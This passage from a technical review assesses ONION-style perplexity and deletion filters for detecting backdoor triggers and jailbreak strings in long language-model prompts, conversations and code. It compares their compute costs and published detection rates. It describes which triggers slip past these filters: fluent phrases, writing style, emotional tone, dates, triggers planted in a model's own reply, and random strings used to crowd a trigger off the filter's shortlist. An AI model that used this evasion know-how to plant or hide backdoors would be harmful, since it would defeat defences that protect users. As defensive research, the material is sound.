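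Overlap also helps the single-pass method when the prompt is too long for the scoring model. With GPT-2, the software could move a 1,024-token window forward by 512 tokens at a time and score only the new tokens. Each token after the first window would have at least 512 tokens before it in its window. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) puts the increase in compute for a simple version at up to the window length divided by the step, a factor of two here.

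### Choosing the window length

Shorter windows are cheaper and give the trigger a higher score, but they leave less context for judging the other words. The table assumes separate windows, a 10,000-word prompt and the same trigger as before:

| Window (tokens) | Trigger's suspicion score | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.8 | 111,000 |
| 20 | 9.4 | 210,000 |
| 40 | 5.3 | 410,000 |
| 100 | 2.3 | 1.0 million |
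| 1,000 | 0.24 | 10 million |

The scores assume an average surprisal of 3 nats at every window length. In practice, the average would rise in short windows because there is less context. If it rose to 4 nats in the 40-token window, the trigger's score would be 13.4, but the scores of many harmless words would rise as well. A threshold in nats is therefore still preferable, even when all the windows are the same length.

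### A long prompt becomes many short ones

If a 10,000-word prompt is split into 250 short windows, the filter can make mistakes in every window. At the error rate measured on clean SST-2 sentences, it would again delete about 330 harmless words, and possibly more because each window lacks the surrounding context.

The single-pass method has fewer candidates, but false alarms still add up across windows. If each clean window has a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, the filter will flag 92% of clean prompts that have 250 windows. Flagging only 5% of them would require a threshold that about one clean window in 4,900 exceeds.

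No published study appears to have tested ONION inside windows on long prompts. The closest substitute is tests on short prompts, which show how the filter performs with little dilution. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* ran ordinary ONION on sets of 100 short prompts, testing each prompt with and without a one-word trigger. The paper's models fill in blanks instead of writing from left to right, but that matters little here because ONION scores only the input.

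In most tests, the trigger was the highest-scoring word in 80% to 91% of prompts, but in one group it was only 33%. When the threshold allowed false alarms on 5% of clean prompts, ONION detected only 12% to 59% of the triggers. A trigger can outscore every other word in its own prompt and still score lower than harmless words in other prompts.

This result counts against scoring in windows. In a prompt with one trigger, 249 of the 250 windows are clean. If each window behaved like one of these short prompts, a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 12 false alarms per prompt, and the filter would still miss at least 40% of triggers.

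ONION may also detect fewer triggers when they have no left-hand context. In the tests, it detected 12% to 51% of triggers when the word "sudo" stood at the front of the prompt, but 56% to 59% when rare words such as "flummoxed" and "kerfuffle" were inserted at random places. The prompts and triggers also differed, so it isn't certain that position explains the gap.

Short text doesn't help the filter catch a trigger that reads naturally. *TrapVLA* (2026) hid fluent trigger phrases in short robot commands, and ONION did not remove a whole trigger at any threshold. At a threshold of 0, it removed part of the trigger from only 4 of 148 commands (2.7%). At −5, it removed part of the trigger from 56.8%, but it also altered 94.6% of the clean commands.

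### Tests of windowed perplexity

The single-pass method has a longer record, though mostly against jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse, without needing a backdoor. Some jailbreaks end in a string of gibberish that an optimisation program found by trial and error, and a scoring model rates this string much as it would a long trigger.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, introduced the windowed filter against such strings. With windows of ten tokens, it caught all of the original 20-token strings. An ordinary perplexity filter caught almost as many. But when the attack was also optimized for low perplexity, nearly all of its strings passed the ordinary filter, while only about 20% passed the windowed one.

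With the same ten-token windows, the filter missed 17% of the adapted 20-token strings, but 32% of the ten-token strings and 27% of the five-token ones. It also flagged about 9% of ordinary instructions, compared with 6% without windows. Jain and colleagues considered losing one normal request in ten unacceptable if the service simply rejected flagged prompts.

Google DeepMind later tried the method on emails containing hidden instructions for Gemini, its chat model. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, got the best trade-off with a 20-token window. The filter detected 81% of gibberish attacks with no false alarms on harmless emails, and 90.5% with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. These percentages would fit 17 and 19 attacks out of 21, so the test may have been small. In the main comparison, at a 1% false-alarm rate, perplexity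 filtering caught none of the attacks written in ordinary language.

The low false-alarm rates also come from email data, which is mostly prose. Chat prompts can contain code, web addresses and mathematics, which Shi and colleagues warn have naturally high perplexity and may need a different threshold or window length.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026) found the same split between gibberish and natural language in a larger comparison, *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, which tested 59 chat models with up to five billion parameters. Windowed perplexity reduced the success of gibberish strings to almost zero and stopped many long jailbreak templates, which had at least one window of odd text. It made virtually no difference to jailbreaks that rephrased the request persuasively. They didn't test average perplexity over the whole prompt because they considered it practically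 meaningless for long attacks.

### Adding up small deviations

A fixed window works best when it matches the length of the inserted text, which the defender doesn't know. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (Alshaalan and Rodrigues, 2026) uses a change-point detector, which looks for the place where the statistics of a text shift and doesn't require choosing a window length.

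Their detector uses entropy, the average surprisal that the model expects for the next token before seeing it. Entropy is high when many continuations seem possible. The detector first measures the typical entropy in the system prompt and how much it varies. It then expresses the entropy at each position in the user's message as a number $Z_t$, which is 0 at the typical level and positive above it. The cumulative-sum rule keeps a running total:

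$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + Z_t), \qquad W_0 = 0$$

In normal text, positive and negative values largely cancel, and the total keeps returning to 0. In an inserted string with raised entropy, the total climbs until it reaches a threshold and sets off an alarm. If the threshold is 10 and every token of the string has a value of 1.5, the alarm comes at the seventh token. The detector places the start of the string just after the last point where the total was 0.

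For each of six chat models, the test used 1,012 jailbreak prompts with inserted strings and 1,012 harmless prompts. The researchers chose harmless prompts with a similar range of perplexities to the more fluent attacks, so whole-message perplexity distinguished attacks from harmless prompts no better than chance.

They measured success with F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. On Llama 2 7B, the change-point detector scored 0.82 and the best windowed perplexity scored 0.74. Flagging every prompt would have scored 0.67, so the windowed method gained little over that baseline. Across the six models, the detector scored 0.77 to 0.85 and the best windowed perplexity 0.74 to 0.83.

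The best window was 15 tokens for one model, 10 for three and 1 for the other two. Windows of 20 tokens, the best length in the Gemini study, did worst on nearly every model. Evidently no single length is best, even for similar kinds of attack.

The detector was also better at locating the inserted text. On Llama 2 7B, 79.6% of the prompts it flagged had alarms only inside the inserted string, compared with 17% to 46% for the windowed methods. Most of the detector's other alarms were on harmless prompts.

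The detector's advantage was less robust than these figures suggest. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues tuned the threshold on some kinds of attack and tested it on another, the detector had an average F1 of 0.45 to 0.49, compared with 0.47 to 0.51 for the best windows. They also used the detector to choose which of 17,297 prompts a slower safety model should check. Only about 4% of the prompts were attacks, but at a setting that preserved the combined system's accuracy, the detector sent about 58% of all prompts to one of the safety models. The harmless prompts in that test were deliberately hard to predict, as code and logs in a chat prompt might be.

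### From inserted strings to a single word

The inserted text in all these jailbreak tests was several tokens long, and most of it was much longer than one word. To see why this length matters, suppose the surprisals of ordinary tokens are independent, with a mean of 3 nats and a standard deviation of 3 nats. The average over a window of *w* tokens then has a standard deviation of 3/√*w*.

Compare a 20-token string whose tokens average 7 nats with a one-word trigger of 12 nats that adds another 3 nats to the words after it. The table shows how many standard deviations the window containing each one lies above the average for ordinary text:

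| Window (tokens) | 20-token string | One-word trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 6.0 | 0.9 |
| 40 | 4.2 | 0.6 |

A 20-token window makes the long string obvious because it averages out random variation while the string's surprisal stays high throughout. The same window almost hides the one-word trigger. The best single-pass window for one word is one token, which is plain surprisal. Real surprisals are more uneven than this calculation assumes, so many harmless names and identifiers would still exceed three standard deviations.

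Deleting the word avoids much of this problem because the other words in the window are present before and after the deletion, so most of their surprisal cancels out in the comparison. This is a good reason to prefer deletion for one-word triggers, even though it takes more computation.

The change-point detector suits one-word triggers even less. It adds up entropy, which measures the model's uncertainty before it sees a token, so the 12 nats of surprisal at "cf" never enter the total. "cf" can raise the total only by making the model less certain about the tokens that follow, and the total soon falls back if the text then continues normally. A version that added up surprisal instead did better on Llama 2 7B, with an F1 of 0.87, and it would register the trigger itself. But the rule is designed to ignore brief spikes like the one a one-word trigger produces.

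The results apply better to a phrase such as "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra", which may split into about ten tokens and so could fit a ten-token window well. But the later tokens of each strange name may be easy to predict from the first ones, and no test has measured how well the phrase stands out among thousands of other words.

### Scoring only the newest turn

In a conversation, the filter can save more work by scoring each piece of text once, when it first arrives. Take the earlier conversation of 20 exchanges with 500 words each. Full leave-one-out deletion over the entire prompt at every turn processes about 718 million tokens. These are the totals for cheaper arrangements:

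| What the filter scores at each turn | Tokens processed over the conversation |
|---|---|
| Entire prompt, in windows of 40 | 4.3 million |
| Newest exchange only, as one text | 5 million |
| Newest exchange only, in windows of 40 | 410,000 |

Scoring only new text reduces computation enough to make even the original method practical when each addition is short. However, a 500-word exchange still dilutes the trigger's signal, and a user who pastes in a 50,000-word document brings back the original problem in a single turn.

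The filter can score only the new text and still use the earlier conversation as context. The change-point detector similarly processes the system prompt first but checks only the user's message for alarms. Including the earlier conversation would stop "Kowalczyk" from looking strange at every mention, and it would add little computation if the software has cached that text. It would also make a repeated trigger less surprising, so the filter would have the best chance of catching the trigger at its first appearance.

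The new text includes anything the system retrieves. In the Gemini study, the filter scored the retrieved email because that was the part an attacker could control. The model's replies also need checking if they quote web pages or files, because a reply can copy a trigger that the filter missed in the original.

The software must also save the filtered version of each message. If it resends the original text with the next message, a trigger that the filter deleted will reach the served model.

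## Can fewer or cheaper deletions find the same word?

Windows reduce computation by shortening the text that the scoring model processes for each deletion. The filter can also test fewer words, delete several at once, reuse earlier computations or use a smaller model.

Most research on reducing this computation comes from context attribution methods, which try to find the parts of a prompt that led a model to its answer. These methods usually delete whole sentences or paragraphs and measure how the probability of the answer changes. ONION deletes single words and measures how the perplexity of the prompt changes, so a shortcut that works for context attribution may fail for ONION.

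### Testing a random sample of words

If the filter tests *k* randomly chosen words out of *n*, it has a *k*/*n* chance of testing a one-word trigger. With 100 words out of 10,000, that is 1%. The chance of catching the trigger is lower still, because the trigger also has to score above the threshold. To have a 50% chance of testing the trigger, the filter needs 5,000 deletions, which is still half as many as testing every word.

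Random sampling is better suited to monitoring a service's traffic than to protecting each user. If an attacker uses the same trigger in 500 long prompts and the filter samples 1% of the words in each, the filter has a 99% chance of testing the trigger at least once, but many of the attacks may succeed before it does.

### Deleting random halves of the prompt

A more efficient kind of sampling deletes many parts at once and works out afterwards which ones mattered. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, apply this to the sentences of a prompt:

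1. Delete each sentence with a probability of one half, and record how likely the model is to give its original answer from what remains.
2. Repeat this with other random selections.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the results from which sentences were present. The method uses LASSO, a form of regression that sets most of the sentences' contributions to zero.

In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences. So few runs can be enough because most sentences hardly affect the answer. If only *k* of *d* sentences matter, the number of runs needed grows roughly with *k* log *d*, so doubling the length of the text adds few runs. The method also found malicious instructions hidden in a text. In 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama 3 8B, the sentence with the highest score contained the instruction.

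Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that the method's predictions were less accurate for single words, and they suggest that it may need more runs. An answer can depend on many separate words, and words also depend on each other more than sentences do.

Perplexity makes the problem much harder because every word contributes some surprisal. In the earlier illustration, ordinary words had independent surprisals whose mean and standard deviation were both 3 nats, and the trigger contributed 15 nats, 12 more than an average word. If the filter deletes a random half of a 10,000-word prompt, the total surprisal typically varies by 3 × √10,000 / 2 = 150 nats from run to run, even after the filter allows for the number of words deleted.

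The filter has to find the trigger's 12 nats within this variation. It can compare the runs that include a word with those that don't, and after *m* runs the difference has a standard error of about 300/√*m* nats. To stand out among 10,000 words, the trigger has to be roughly four standard errors above an average word, which takes 10,000 runs. That is as many as testing every word separately, although each run covers only half the text. Deleting a random 1% of the words each time, instead of half, takes the same number of runs.

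Results on real text would probably be worse than this calculation suggests, because removing half the words leaves the rest almost unreadable and makes ordinary words surprising too.

### Estimating every deletion from a few runs

*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method whose number of runs doesn't depend on prompt length. The method gives each token a weight that controls how much the rest of the model can draw on it, so it can fade a token gradually instead of deleting it. It calculates how the output responds when many weights change in random directions, then uses these responses to estimate the effect of removing each token.

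The guarantee requires the model to be stable, which roughly means that the more complicated effects of changing several weights together are small. To estimate every effect to within an error of *ε*, the number of runs then grows in proportion to:

$$\frac{\sqrt{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}$$

Liaw and colleagues also proved that no method with the same kind of access to the model can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

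Dilution makes the effect that the filter has to measure very small. In a 10,000-token prompt, deleting the example trigger lowers the average surprisal by 12/10,000, or 0.0012 nats. For an error of 0.001, the formula gives about 2,600 runs, times the method's unknown constant. At 100,000 tokens, the error has to be ten times smaller, and the formula gives about 30,000 runs, times the same constant. So the number of runs would still grow about as fast as the prompt, unless longer prompts also turned out to be more stable.

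The only experiment used a single prompt with 12 short passages and a one-billion-parameter model. Liaw and colleagues call it a proof of concept and say that deleting each passage in turn may be faster at that size.

### Reusing computations and using smaller models

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) combines several ways to reduce the computation needed for leave-one-out deletion. Only prefix caching leaves the scores unchanged. If the filter deletes word 6,000, it can reuse the stored computations for the first 5,999 words and process only the words after the deleted one. On average, this saves half the computation.

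AttriBoT also uses three approximations. A small proxy model can replace the large model whose answer is being explained. Pruning uses the proxy to rank the passages, then tests only the highest-ranked ones with the large model. Hierarchical deletion first removes whole groups of sentences, such as paragraphs, then tests individual sentences only in the groups with the largest effects.

The table gives the number of arithmetic operations for a text of *C* passages with *T* tokens each. The large model has *P* parameters and the proxy has *P′*. Pruning keeps a fraction *α* of the passages, while hierarchical deletion uses groups of *H* passages and keeps a fraction *β* of the groups. The last column is an example for a very long text, with a large model of 70 billion parameters, a proxy of 8 billion, *α* = *β* = 0.1, and *H* = 10.

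| Method | Operations | Speed-up in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Plain leave-one-out | $2PTC(C-1)$ | 1 |
| Prefix caching | $PTC(C-1)$ | 2 |
| Proxy model | $2P'TC(C-1)$ | 8.8 |
| Pruning with a proxy | $2PTC\left[(\alpha^2 + P'/P)\,C - \alpha - P'/P\right]$ | 8.0 |
| Hierarchical deletion | $2PTC\left[(\beta^2 + 1/H)\,C - \beta - 1\right]$ | 9.1 |

In practice, prefix caching made the calculation about 1.6 times as fast, not twice. Combining the methods gave speed-ups of more than 300 times.

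Liu and colleagues checked the approximations on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The effect of deleting a paragraph correlated at 0.97 with the sum of the effects of deleting each of its sentences separately. Sentence scores from a 70-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.94 with those from an 8-billion-parameter model of the same family, and at 0.88 with those from a 1-billion-parameter model.

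These correlations measure how sentences and paragraphs affect the model's answer, not how words affect the prompt's perplexity, so they don't show that the approximations would work for ONION. Prefix caching does work for ONION, since it doesn't depend on what the filter measures. It reduces the number of tokens processed for a 10,000-word prompt from 100 million to about 50 million. With caching, the filter uses as much compute as a 70-billion-parameter model reading the prompt when the prompt is about 1,130 words long, rather than 565, but the filter's compute still grows with the square of the prompt's length.

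ONION already saves most of the computation that a small model can save, because it measures perplexity with GPT-2 instead of the served model. It could use an even simpler scorer, such as KillBadCode's model with a three-token context.

A proxy would be unsuitable for a backdoor filter that measures how deletions affect the answer. Suppose the served model complies with a harmful request because the prompt contains "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra". A clean model from the same family doesn't have the backdoor, so deleting the phrase should hardly change the probability it gives to that answer. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) describes a deletion defence that avoids this problem by measuring changes in the backdoored model's own response. That requires a new response for each deletion, and according to the paper, the defence can handle only single-word triggers.

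### Predicting the effects of deletion

Software can also learn to predict the effects of deletions, so it doesn't have to delete anything from a new prompt. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) trains a predictor on the model's attention, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. Training still requires deletions, but the same predictor then works for other prompts.

In *Jevidence*, Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026) trained a similar predictor on the results of leave-one-out deletion, for classifiers built from language models. They used it to rank a document's sentences and table rows by how well each supported the answer. The predictor added 2% to 7% to the time a classifier needed for a decision and was 33 to 36 times as fast as leave-one-out deletion. It also matched human judgements better than the deletions it had learned from, partly because deleting one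 piece of evidence has little effect when another piece supports the same answer.

A predictor of suspicion scores would be less useful, because a single pass of the scoring model already gives the surprisal of every word, which is most of a rare trigger's score. The predictor would only have to estimate how much each word affects the surprisal of the words after it. Neither study tested such a predictor.

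### Deleting blocks before words

Hierarchical deletion would save a lot of computation if it could find the right part of the prompt. The filter could split a 10,000-word prompt into 100 blocks of 100 words, delete each block separately and keep the ten whose removal helped most. It would then test the 1,000 remaining words one at a time in the shortened text. Each stage processes about a million tokens, for a total of about 2 million, compared with 100 million when each word is deleted from the full prompt.

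The first stage can easily miss a one-word trigger. With the same illustrative figures as before, the surprisals of 100 ordinary words add up to about 300 nats, but this total typically varies by 3 × √100, or 30 nats, from block to block. The trigger adds only 12 nats. A block with several surnames or web addresses can easily have a higher total than the trigger's block, which the filter would then discard.

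Smaller blocks make the trigger easier to find but require more deletions. The last column gives the chance that the trigger's block is among the top 10%, assuming that the totals follow a normal distribution:

| Words per block | Deletions in the first stage | Typical variation between blocks (nats) | Chance of keeping the trigger's block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 30 | 19% |
| 25 | 400 | 15 | 32% |
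| 10 | 1,000 | 9.5 | 49% |
| 4 | 2,500 | 6 | 76% |

With blocks of 100 words, the filter does only about twice as well as choosing ten blocks at random. Real surprisals are more uneven than this. A single random identifier can account for more than 100 nats, so the filter's chances could be lower in practice.

Searching by blocks works better when the attacker inserts whole instructions and the software measures their effect on the answer. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *TracLLM* on documents averaging about 10,600 to 18,400 words. At five random places in each document, they inserted an instruction to give a particular wrong answer. They then divided the text into 100-word passages. Their method measures the effect of groups of passages, keeps the five groups with the largest effects, splits each in half and repeats until only single passages remain.

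| Method | Selected passages that were malicious (%) | Time per document (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 17–21 | 182–464 |
| ContextCite with 500 runs | 72–90 | 362–648 |
| TracLLM | 94–98 | 359–645 |
| Each passage alone | 94–98 | 4–5 |

Leave-one-out deletion did badly because the instruction appeared several times, so deleting one copy left others that still produced the wrong answer. Repeated triggers cause a similar problem for ONION.

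TracLLM was slower than leave-one-out here, partly because it tests each group in combination with many others. Giving the model one passage at a time was far faster and just as accurate, because each copy of the instruction could produce the wrong answer on its own. When the attacker inserted the instruction only once, TracLLM found 93% of the malicious passages, compared with 84% for testing each passage alone. For a perplexity filter, the equivalent of testing each passage alone is scoring each window separately.

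### Deleting whole lines of code

Code divides naturally into lines, and some backdoor triggers are complete lines that do nothing. Tsai, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Natural Language Perplexity*, built a detector called DEPA to find such lines in the training data of code models. It deletes each line in turn and records the perplexity of the rest. A line's score is the average perplexity of all the versions in which a different line is missing:

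$$\text{score}_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} p_j$$

Here $p_j$ is the perplexity without line *j*, and *n* is the number of lines. The sum leaves out $p_i$, so a line scores high if removing it makes the program much more fluent. The ranking is therefore the same as under ONION's rule applied to whole lines.

DEPA instead flags a line whose score is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the average for the file. Dilution shrinks both the standard deviation and the differences between scores, so the same threshold can work for short and long files. But a longer file has more lines that could exceed the threshold by chance. If the scores followed a normal distribution, about 7% of harmless lines would exceed it.

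In the tests, 5% of the programs contained inserted code. Tsai and colleagues compared DEPA with ONION, using the same seven-billion-parameter model, CodeLlama, for both:

| Measure | DEPA | ONION |
|---|---|---|
| F1 for detecting poisoned programs | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Programs processed per minute | 88.16 | 3.71 |
| Time for programs with 20 inserted segments (minutes) | 8 | 215 |

Both F1 scores are low. Flagging every program would have scored about 0.10, and ONION did hardly better. If DEPA found every poisoned program, its F1 of 0.28 would mean that about five in six of the programs it flagged were clean. A threshold of 1.9 standard deviations raised DEPA's average F1 to 0.45, which suggests that false alarms were much of the problem.

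DEPA also slowed down on longer programs, from 149 programs a minute when they averaged 8 lines to 5.47 when they averaged 27. On the longer programs, it was still about 13 times as fast as ONION with the same model. In the test with 20 inserted segments, about 86% of the code was the attacker's, and ONION was slightly better than DEPA at locating it.

DEPA was built to clean training data, where discarding a good program does little harm, but deleting a line from a user's code could break the program. Line deletion also suits triggers that fill whole lines, as they did in these tests. If an attacker put "cf" into an otherwise normal comment, deleting the line would remove the trigger along with the words around it. The trigger's effect would then have to be large enough to stand out from the ordinary variation between lines.

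### Choosing candidates before deleting them

A two-stage filter first uses a quick test to choose which words to try deleting. The simplest version runs the scoring model over the prompt once, then tries deleting only the 100 words with the highest surprisal, one at a time. For a 10,000-word prompt, this means processing about a million tokens if each deletion requires a pass over the whole text. If the filter stores its earlier computations and rescores only the ten tokens after each deleted word, the total is about 11,000 tokens, roughly 10% more than a single pass.

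This would work well for a trigger like "cf", which has a surprisal of 12 nats, but the first stage would miss several other kinds:

- **A trigger that mainly disturbs the words after it.** A familiar word in an odd place might have a surprisal of only 6 nats but add 9 nats to the following words. Deleting it would remove 15 nats, as with "cf", but the first stage considers only the 6.
- **A natural sentence.** If every word is easy to predict, none of them reaches the shortlist. The same is true of triggers based on sentence structure or style.
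- **Later copies of a repeated trigger.** The first copy may reach the shortlist, but the scoring model finds the others easier to predict.
- **A rare word in a prompt full of random strings.** A log with several hundred random identifiers could fill all 100 places. An attacker could also add such strings on purpose to push the trigger off the list.

A longer shortlist helps with the last problem but requires more deletions. The shortlist also does little to prevent false alarms, since the harmless words that score highest after deletion often have the highest surprisal too.

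Pruning in AttriBoT has a similar weakness. When an 8-billion-parameter model selected ten passages for a 70-billion-parameter model to test, the selection included 85% of the passages with unusually large effects on the answer. The large model never tested the other 15%, so it couldn't recover them.

The first stage can also decide which whole inputs need checking. In AttDef, the defence by Li and colleagues, the separate model that does this is ELECTRA, which was trained to recognise words that somebody has swapped for others. One suspicious token is enough for it to flag an input. The table shows how often ELECTRA flagged clean inputs and inputs with triggers:

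| Dataset | Average length (words) | Clean inputs flagged (%) | Inputs with rare trigger words flagged (%) | Inputs with a trigger sentence flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 19 | 23.83 | 86.29 | 73.79 |
| OLID | 24 | 74.27 | 88.85 | 83.84 |
| AG News | 38 | 42.13 | 83.88 | 61.18 |
| IMDB | 231 | 92.96 | 96.80 | 98.76 |

On SST-2, this first stage clears three-quarters of the clean sentences, which then need no further processing. On IMDB it clears only 7% of the clean reviews. Li and colleagues attribute this to the length of the reviews, and a rough calculation supports that explanation. If each word had the same independent chance of a false alarm, the SST-2 result would imply a rate of about 1.4% per word, and ELECTRA would flag 96% of clean 231-word reviews. At that rate, it would flag practically every 10,000-word prompt. ELECTRA flags the tweets in OLID more often than their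 length would suggest, probably because it mistakes informal language for outlier words.

On the shorter texts, ELECTRA also missed 14% of the SST-2 sentences with a rare trigger word and 39% of the AG News items with a trigger sentence. The second stage never examines the missed inputs, so it can't catch their triggers.

### Comparing the methods

The compute calculations below assume a prompt of 10,000 words, one token per word, and the same illustrative trigger as before. They leave out attention, which would add to the totals.

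| Method | Tokens processed | What it can find | Tests on long texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full leave-one-out deletion | 100 million | Single odd words, with a threshold adjusted for length | Reviews of about 230 words, with conflicting results |
| Full deletion with prefix caching | 50 million | The same words | Only for the effect of sentences and paragraphs on answers |
| 100 random positions | 1 million | A one-word trigger at most 1% of the time | None known |
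| Random halves with regression | 50 million (10,000 runs) | Single odd words, if the rest stays readable enough | Whole Wikipedia articles, but only for effects on answers |
| Estimating all deletions from a few runs | Depends on the accuracy needed | Effects larger than the estimation error | None; one prompt with 12 short passages |
| Learned predictor | 10,000 | Sentences that support an answer | Documents of about 37 sentences or similar units |
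| Blocks of 100 words, then single words | 2 million | Long odd passages; a one-word trigger about 19% of the time | Documents of 10,000 to 18,000 words, but only for effects on answers |
| Whole lines of ten words | 10 million | Inserted lines of code | None; programs averaged at most 27 lines |
| One pass, then 100 candidates with ten tokens rescored | 11,000 | Words that are very surprising themselves | None known |
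| ELECTRA, then full deletion | About 100 million, since ELECTRA would flag nearly every prompt | Single odd words in flagged prompts | ELECTRA alone, on reviews of about 230 words |
| Deletion inside windows of 40 words | 410,000 | Single odd words, but with less context to judge them | None known |

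## What have tests on chat models, conversations and agents found?

Researchers have tested ONION on several chat models since 2025. In the clearest of these tests, it caught about half of the triggers made of inserted words, but very few of those based on a fluent phrase, a writing style or the length of the prompt. None of the studies examined here ran leave-one-out filtering on prompts of thousands of tokens, so we learn more from them about how detection varies with the kind of trigger than with prompt length.

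### Rare words in chat prompts

In the ConfGuard study, which also timed the filter, Wang and colleagues tested a backdoored Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two multiple-choice datasets, SIQA and CommonsenseQA, and on UltraChat, which contains general chat prompts. They used GPT-2 as the scoring model and set the threshold to 5. As in the timing test, they counted a trigger as detected if filtering turned a malicious answer into a harmless one.

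They trained separate backdoors to produce three malicious answers: a web link, a hidden button for a web page, and a command that downloads and runs a program. The table shows how often ONION detected rare trigger words such as "cf" and "mn":

| Malicious answer | SIQA (%) | UltraChat (%) | CommonsenseQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web link | 21.0 | 54.7 | 57.6 |
| Hidden button | 65.8 | 57.6 | 9.0 |
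| Command | 3.6 | 54.2 | 2.7 |

The choice of malicious answer shouldn't matter this much, because ONION reads only the prompt and would delete the same words in each case. The differences may come from how Wang and colleagues counted backdoored prompts. They classed a prompt as backdoored if the answer contained the attacker's text, whether or not the prompt contained a trigger. For the command on CommonsenseQA, the false-alarm rates of four detection methods were 6.89%, 13.79%, 34.48% and 51.72%, all multiples of 1/29. This suggests that only 29 test prompts got a normal answer, although half of the prompts had no trigger. If the backdoor activated almost every time, even without a trigger, deleting the trigger couldn't change the answer, and the 2.7% is weak evidence of how well the filter works.

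The UltraChat results are steadier and probably a better guide. ONION's false-alarm rate for rare words was also below 0.5% there, but this rate doesn't show how many harmless words the filter deleted, because a clean prompt could cause a false alarm only if its answer was malicious before filtering.

Dilution may explain some of the missed triggers. In text with an average surprisal of 3 nats, the 15-nat trigger from the earlier examples scores above 5 only in prompts of up to about 40 tokens. Wang and colleagues don't give the lengths of their prompts, so it's unclear how many of the misses occurred in longer ones.

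The filter detected far fewer of the triggers that had no odd word. In the main comparison, ONION detected 0.8% to 7.1% of triggers based on sentence structure and 1.9% to 20% of those based on a biblical, Shakespearean or poetic style. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) reports a similar difference for a simpler filter that measures the perplexity of the whole prompt. That filter could remove most prompts with trigger words or sentences but had difficulty detecting style triggers.

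### Two ordinary words, a date and a tone of voice

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, tested the use of an emotional tone, such as hostility or enthusiasm, as a trigger. One example puts "ALRIGHT, LISTEN HERE!" before an ordinary request. They compared emotional triggers with other triggers on four open models of about seven billion parameters each: Llama 2, Vicuna, Mistral and Qwen2.5.

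The models classified news items from AG News, sorted questions from a dataset called TREC, and followed general instructions from Alpaca. GPT-2 was again the scoring model, with a threshold that flagged about 5% of clean texts. Liu and colleagues don't state the lengths of the inputs. These are the attack success rates for Llama 2 before and after filtering:

| Trigger | AG News (%) | TREC (%) | Alpaca (%) |
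|---|---|---|---|
| "Instantly" and "frankly", both required | 96.70 → 25.75 | 97.60 → 48.80 | 89.95 → 11.67 |
| "Current year: 2024" at the start | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | Not tested |
| Emotional tone | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 99.55 → 99.45 |

Across all the models, attack success after filtering ranged from 1.60% for the two-word trigger with Mistral on TREC to 100% for the date and the emotional tone. Filtering also lowered accuracy on clean texts, by up to about four points on TREC.

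The two-word trigger works only if both words are present, so the filter can stop it by deleting either one. With the paired triggers in *BadPre*, one remaining word was enough for the attack to work. The filter flagged 50.5% of AG News items and 52.4% of TREC questions with the two-word trigger, and attack success fell by about half in most tests on these two datasets.

At that detection rate, attack success on Mistral and TREC should have fallen from 89.8% to about 43%, but it fell to 1.60%. On Alpaca, the filter flagged only 9.7% of the instructions with the trigger, yet attack success fell by 78 points. Liu and colleagues don't explain either gap, so the lowest figures are weak evidence that the filter works well. Hasan and Hossain (2026) report in the literature review of *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* that the inventors of this attack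 found ONION ineffective against it.

The results for emotional tone are more consistent. The filter flagged 3.5% to 5.8% of the emotional texts, about the same share as of clean texts. When Liu and colleagues removed the emoji and normalised capital letters and repeated punctuation, the attack still worked in 93.1% of cases on average. It stopped working altogether when they rewrote the requests in a neutral tone.

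### A trigger in the model's own answer

In a conversation, the trigger can come from the model's own answer instead of the user's message. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Plants the Trigger*, tested two-turn conversations in which an innocent question led the model to use the word "dormant" in its answer. If the user then made a harmful request, the backdoored model usually complied.

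The tests covered three versions each of Llama 2, Mistral, Gemma and DeepSeek-R1, with different amounts of poisoned training data. They measured attack success only in conversations where "dormant" had appeared. On every version of Mistral and Gemma, attack success was 100% with and without ONION. On Llama 2, it fell from 93.75% to 84.21% with ONION in the version with the least poisoned data, but hardly changed in the version with the most.

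On one version of DeepSeek-R1, attack success rose from 83.78% to 90.32% with the filter. These percentages fit 31 of 37 conversations without the filter and 28 of 31 with it, so the rise could easily be due to chance.

Zhang and colleagues don't give the threshold, the scoring model or the length of the conversations. They also don't make clear whether the filter checked the model's answers. If it checked only the user's messages, the trigger wasn't in the text it checked. If it also checked the answers, "dormant" may have been too predictable to stand out, since it fits naturally into a sentence about a volcano or an unused bank account. Length is unlikely to explain why the filter missed the trigger, because the first question asked for a one-sentence answer.

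The same study describes two earlier kinds of attack on conversations. One spreads the trigger words over several user messages, and the other uses the turn number as the trigger. A filter can defeat the first kind if the backdoor needs every trigger word and at least one looks odd, but none stands out if each suits its own message. In the second kind, there is no trigger word for the filter to delete.

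### Agents and their memories

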